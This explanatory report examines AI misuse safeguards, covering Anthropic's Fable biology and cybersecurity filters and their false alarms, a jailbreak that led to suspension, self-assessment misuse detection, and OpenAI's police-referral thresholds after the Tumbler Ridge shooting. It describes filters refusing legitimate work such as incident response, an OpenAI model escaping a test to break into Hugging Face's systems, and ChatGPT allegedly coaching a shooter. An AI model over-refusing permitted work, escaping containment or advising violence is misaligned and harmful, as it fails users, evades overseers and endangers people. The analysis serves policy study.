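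Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the broad one let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

### How often it triggers

Anthropic reported at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20, and each request had the same independent chance of triggering the filters, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about one request in 400 triggered them. The 5% figure also includes warranted interventions, but these are probably a small share because few users are attackers.

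The average is a poor guide to the rate in any one profession. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw Fable switch to Opus on about 8% of the company's test tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure because most sessions involve neither subject.

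In Anthropic's early tests for misses, people searched for over 1,000 hours, in a programme that paid for successful attempts, without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filter across many kinds of request. But a jailbreak later prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. It brought them back around 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The loss from a miss therefore included a period when Anthropic could not offer either model and its customers could not use them.

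### Changes up to version 5.2

| 2026 | Change to the filter |
|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked and a large safety margin in cybersecurity |
| July | Fable 5 returns with an additional classifier |
| August | A new biology classifier causes about 85% fewer switches on biology requests |
| September | Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin but fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch |
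| November | Fable 5.2 still switches often on cybersecurity and on much professional biology |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms or lab results now rarely cause a switch. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate for either version. The 85% figure covers only the reduction in alarms, as in most hospital studies of alarm settings. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling requests apart and has a less strict boundary, but it is unclear how much each change contributed to the reduction.

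Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. A wider margin on the same classifier would have caused more false alarms, so either the classifier improved or the reduction came from other fields, such as biology. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic's false-positive counts also leave out many harmless requests that the filter blocks. The company counts a false positive when the filter blocks something it was not designed to block. If a chemist designing a medicine gets the weaker model, Anthropic doesn't count that as a false positive, because it blocks drug design on purpose. By the definition used for the other cases, it is a false alarm because the request was harmless. The filter could have zero false positives by Anthropic's count and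 still be unusable for most of the pharmaceutical industry.

By November, the filters also covered a few kinds of AI development, such as designing specialised chips. Users who try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get a refusal instead of an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, and its billing rules suggest that false alarms are most common there. It charges for requests blocked before any output in biology, distillation and AI development, which it describes as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but not for those blocked in other categories.

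A false alarm can affect more than one answer, because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, it may trigger the filter again.

### What legitimate users lose

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters, so the difference between their scores shows how much the filters lower performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) relays a footnote by Anthropic saying that the cybersecurity filter lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. The tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, so false alarms caused the whole loss. At least 5% of the attempts must have triggered the filter, and probably more, since the weaker model would have completed some of the tasks anyway.

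Any measured false-positive rate can go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test using harmless exam questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

Security teams have complained most strongly. In *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes what happened after an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and this delayed its response. Bianco points out that few organisations have the expertise to make such a switch during an attack.

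This is one incident, and Bianco gives no refusal rate, but it shows how much the harm from a false alarm can vary. A needless refusal is usually a nuisance, but during an attack it could let an intruder do more damage. If the refusal were 100 times as harmful as usual, the threshold for refusing should be about 100 times as high. A filter that only reads the request can't easily detect such an emergency, and an attacker could pretend to be in one. Anthropic lists responding to attacks and taking malicious software apart as benign uses, so blocking them would be an error by its own definition.

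Bianco also argues that the filters mostly burden defenders, because attackers can choose models with fewer restrictions. If those models are as useful to an attacker as Fable, blocking Fable's answer prevents little harm and the threshold should rise. Bianco thinks freely downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic is concerned about the remaining gap, especially in the ability to find flaws that other models miss.

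### Access for vetted professionals

Anthropic has mainly answered these complaints by giving vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. At launch, only its existing security partners could use Mythos 5, and the company planned to admit a few biologists. By November, any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

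Vetting works because harmful requests are rarer among vetted users. Suppose one in 10,000 of the public's requests in a flagged field is harmful, but only one in a million of those from vetted professionals. By the likelihood-ratio rule, a professional's request would have to look about 100 times as suspicious to be worth blocking. A vetted penetration tester and a stranger can therefore get different answers to the same question, which a single cut-off for everyone would not allow.

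A company under attack can't wait for an application to go through, so the programmes help only those who apply in advance. The programmes also depend on good vetting. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening.

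The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges. If one in a million was harmful, about 133 harmful exchanges went unfiltered. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of flagged traffic, so anyone looking for suspicious exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms and attacks spread over many requests.

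### Checking conversations after the answer

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a way for Anthropic to check this traffic. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then generates a report on whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look, with a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

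The assessment comes too late to block the answer, but a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user either. A false alarm mainly wastes reviewers' time and takes away some of the user's privacy when a person reads the conversation. Depending on what the reviewer finds, the company may close the account, and some companies may report the user to the police.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an attack that neither flags doesn't count as a miss, and an attack that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm.

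The difference could be large. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment also flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the classifier flagged. If those 780 include all 200 harmless ones, and self-assessment catches none of the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, it has found only 58% of the harmful conversations. If all 780 are harmful and it also catches the 200 that the classifier missed, it has found 98%. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so at least some of its extra flags are probably correct.

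A 1% false-alarm rate also produces many flags on a popular chatbot. The table shows what would happen with a million conversations.

| Share the stronger classifier would flag | Flagged by both | Flagged only by self-assessment | Share of flags the stronger classifier agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

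If a reviewer can read 100 conversations a day, about 10,000 needless flags a day would occupy 100 people. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most urgent cases and stop when they run out of time. How well this works depends on how many harmless conversations also get high scores, which the 1% figure doesn't measure. A company could also run the stronger classifier on only the flagged conversations, which would take far less compute than running it on all of them.

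### When the filter holds up a release

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers did not yet meet the company's standard for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause had already delayed some launches.

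A more capable model makes each miss worse, because an attacker gains more from an answer. With the same classifier, the company has to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. In the bell-curve example with a sensitivity of 3, cutting the miss rate from 16% to 2% raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 16%. Beyond some point, the filter interrupts so many legitimate users that the company has little reason to release the model without a better classifier.

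In June, Anthropic had avoided a similar wait by blocking nearly all of biology, which was tolerable because most people don't use Fable for biology. The same approach would do more damage in cybersecurity, which overlaps with ordinary programming, one of the main uses of these models. The points that Fable 5.1 lost on Terminal-Bench show that the filter already affects programmers whose work is unrelated to security.

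Amodei did not say what the standard was or how far the classifiers fell short of it. They may have missed too many attacks, raised too many false alarms, or both. A published limit on each error rate would let customers judge how long the pause might last, and let outsiders check whether the classifiers had improved or Anthropic had relaxed the standard.

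## When a chatbot company tells the police about a user

Withholding an answer does little to stop a user who already has a weapon and a plan, but a chatbot company can tell the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this when it judges the danger serious enough. In June 2025 it banned a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over chats about violence, but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people there, six of them at a school.

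### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a chain of decisions, each with its own threshold. The last column of the table adds the likely harm of a wrong decision.

| Decision | What has to be true | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Software detects signs of a possible violation | A stranger reads a private chat |
| Ban | A reviewer finds a serious enough violation | The user loses the account unless an appeal succeeds |
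| Deeper investigation | There are signs of potentially serious harm in the real world | More staff examine the user's chats |
| Police referral | There is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Police question or arrest a harmless person |

Reviewers read the flagged chat in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Most bans involve only OpenAI and the user.

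The thresholds get stricter from the software to the reviewers to the investigators because later mistakes do more harm. A reviewer can dismiss a false flag in minutes, but nobody can undo a police visit. The drawback is that a real threat reaches the police only if every stage passes it on. If each stage passed on 80% of the real threats it received (an invented figure), the police would hear about only 51%.

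Escalation reaches the police only for threats to other people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company was not reporting users at risk of harming themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

The fullest account of the decision is a letter that O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered both banning it and referring it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not specify what the user had written and said only that the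 chats raised concerns about possible violent intentions.

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, states that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the chats, that some wanted to tell the Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the shooting go further, alleging that its investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. If they are right, the case met the investigators' threshold but not the stricter one that executives applied. In either version, the automatic flag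 worked, so more sensitive software would not have changed the decision.

OpenAI may have been right that an attack was not imminent, because the shooting came more than seven months later. Requiring imminence makes sense if the company can keep watching and refer the user once the danger grows, much as a car can wait for a better view of an obstacle. But the ban stopped the user from writing more on that account, and OpenAI's system for catching returning users failed to detect the shooter's second account. By banning the user without a referral, OpenAI cut off its best source of later warnings and left the police without the evidence OpenAI already had.

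### What came out afterwards

The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*). OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public, and shared that with the police too.

In September 2026, news reports described chats in which ChatGPT allegedly coached the shooter. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the chatbot vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom in one chat. In *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, Follman (2026) quotes it advising the user to "be clever about it". If accurate, these reports are strong evidence that ChatGPT answered badly. They count against the referral decision only if the reviewers could see the same exchanges in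 June 2025, which rules out anything from the second account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its current rules, but that is a judgment about a case whose outcome is already known. It would be more informative to know how many other accounts OpenAI would have referred under those rules, and how many of those users never hurt anyone.

The main change is that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider it imminent. The published wording is also firmer. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm; in April 2026, it wrote that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm.

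O'Leary places the work with outside experts on these criteria "several months" before the letter, so some changes may have been in effect before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary mentions no such review in the letter. Rechecking old cases after lowering a threshold takes little work if few of them came close to a referral, and here it might have led OpenAI to alert the police in time.

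OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of its automatic thresholds.

### How many harmless people a referral system catches

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company did not give the number for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to charges. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026), so OpenAI made roughly one referral that quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users.

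OpenAI did not disclose how many people its software flags, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose one user in 10 million is planning an attack in a given week, and the software flags 90% of these planners and 0.1% of harmless users. Reviewers then refer 80% of the flagged planners and one in 1,000 of the flagged harmless users to the police.

| In one week | Planning an attack | Harmless |
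|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 | about 900 million |
| Flagged by software | 81 | about 900,000 |
| Referred to police | 65 | about 900 |

Even with such careful reviewers, 93% of the referrals would be false alarms. There would be about 12,500 referrals a quarter, roughly 60 times as many as OpenAI reported. OpenAI must therefore clear harmless users far more reliably than in this example. It could do so with better detection or a stricter threshold that also misses more real threats, but we can't tell which from the number of referrals alone.

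OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. To estimate the miss rate, OpenAI would also have to follow up cases that reviewers considered but did not refer.

### Arguments for more and less reporting

A referral system could be worthwhile even if most referrals are false alarms. Suppose that an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and that referring people who would otherwise attack prevents half of those attacks. By the expected-cost rule, the company should then refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of attacking. In the example above, the people it refers have about a 1 in 15 chance of attacking, so it should refer many more people.

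This calculation supports those who want more reporting, including the plaintiffs, who argue that OpenAI had enough evidence to act. The case for less reporting depends largely on harms that the calculation leaves out or underestimates.

A needless police visit can cause harm. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrive unannounced. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. They accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

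The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, which could show whether he was planning something or the chatbot was steering a fantasy. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. It may be right, but a prevented murder and a false alarm can look the same because nobody dies in either case. We therefore can't work out how many referrals were needless by counting those that ended without violence.

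Reporting can also change what people tell the chatbot. Some harmless users would stop discussing violent thoughts and lose a chance to calm down or find help. Some dangerous ones would hide their plans, which would raise the miss rate. In its main statements on referrals, OpenAI emphasises privacy but doesn't estimate either effect.

The effect would have to be large to justify a much stricter threshold. If every needless referral also led 100 people to stop confiding in ChatGPT, and each loss was a tenth as bad as a police visit, the threshold in the calculation would rise from 1 in 5,000 to only about 1 in 450.

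The extra work for the police could matter more. Officers have to find the person, read the chats and decide whether to visit, often with less context than the company has. If hundreds of weak referrals led them to treat each new one as routine, a lower threshold could prevent fewer attacks than a higher one, as with the reviewer who tires in the first worked example. A company can reduce this risk by ranking its referrals and sending the full conversation with each one.

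Privacy also matters to people whom the police never contact, because reviewers have to read many harmless chats to find a few dangerous ones. Tech Policy Press's *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* notes that people have previously used child safety to argue for weaker privacy protections, but questions whether child safety and privacy always have to conflict.

### Milder responses

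Responses milder than a police referral can have lower thresholds, just as switching to a weaker model can. Suppose a needless crisis-line message is a ten-thousandth as bad as a needless police visit, and a warranted message prevents a hundredth as much harm as a warranted referral. The threshold for sending the message is then about a hundredth of the threshold for a referral.

ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this could fail in long conversations, where ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. Its classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts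 had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. This large relative reduction doesn't show how many people in distress still get a bad answer.

**Alerts to parents.** Parents who link their account to their teenager's may get an alert if software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. They can't read the conversations, and the alert includes only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In August 2026, OpenAI also planned to add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

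A false alert may lead only to an awkward conversation, but it could do more damage in a family where the teenager has reason to fear a parent. Teenagers whose parents never link an account get no protection from these alerts.

**Trusted contacts.** In February 2026, OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults that lets users choose someone who may be notified if they need support. A false alarm is less intrusive when the user has chosen the contact in advance. The feature probably helps more with suicide than with planned attacks, since someone who intends to kill others has little reason to sign up.

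**Age prediction.** In January 2026, OpenAI started using software to estimate whether a user is under 18. Users it classifies as minors automatically get a version with more protections, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. An adult misclassified as a minor keeps the account and can remove the restrictions by verifying their age. Verification may require an identity document. OpenAI called this requirement "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

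Adults mistaken for minors can reverse the mistake, so OpenAI can tolerate far more false alarms than it could with police referrals. If 90% of 900 million users were adults and the software mistook 2% of them for minors, about 16 million adults would get the teen version. Both percentages are invented, and OpenAI has not committed to including the real error rates in its safety report. A minor mistaken for an adult misses the extra protections, unless they gave their real age.

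Those protections are also imperfect. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas. So even a correct age estimate does not guarantee a safe answer.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks to users of all ages. OpenAI doesn't have to identify dangerous users to do this, but researchers and journalists lose the detail too. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone fixates on hurting another person. Like a ban, this could cut off later warnings unless a reviewer looks at the chat first.

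### Lawsuits and proposed laws

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). It is unclear whether those protocols would have to include telling the police. The founder of an AI safety group said in the article that the bill's effectiveness depended on how the details were worked out. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

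After the September reports about the shooter's chats, Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but did not make clear whether he meant the existing bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026). The bill was still a proposal at the end of September.

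British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California. Sharma said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Families have also filed several lawsuits alleging that chats with ChatGPT encouraged or contributed to harm involving their children. OpenAI disputes the allegations and says it has kept strengthening its safety systems, according to NBC Palm Springs. A court could rule on these claims without deciding when a company should call the police.

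The lawsuits still affect the threshold, because they make failures to report dangerous users more expensive for OpenAI. People who receive a needless police visit may never learn why the officers came, and are less likely to sue. A law requiring companies to report would add to this imbalance if it punished only failures to report, because a company's safest course would be to refer almost anyone its reviewers had doubts about. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring human review before each referral and an independent audit of a sample of cases, including some the company decided not to refer.
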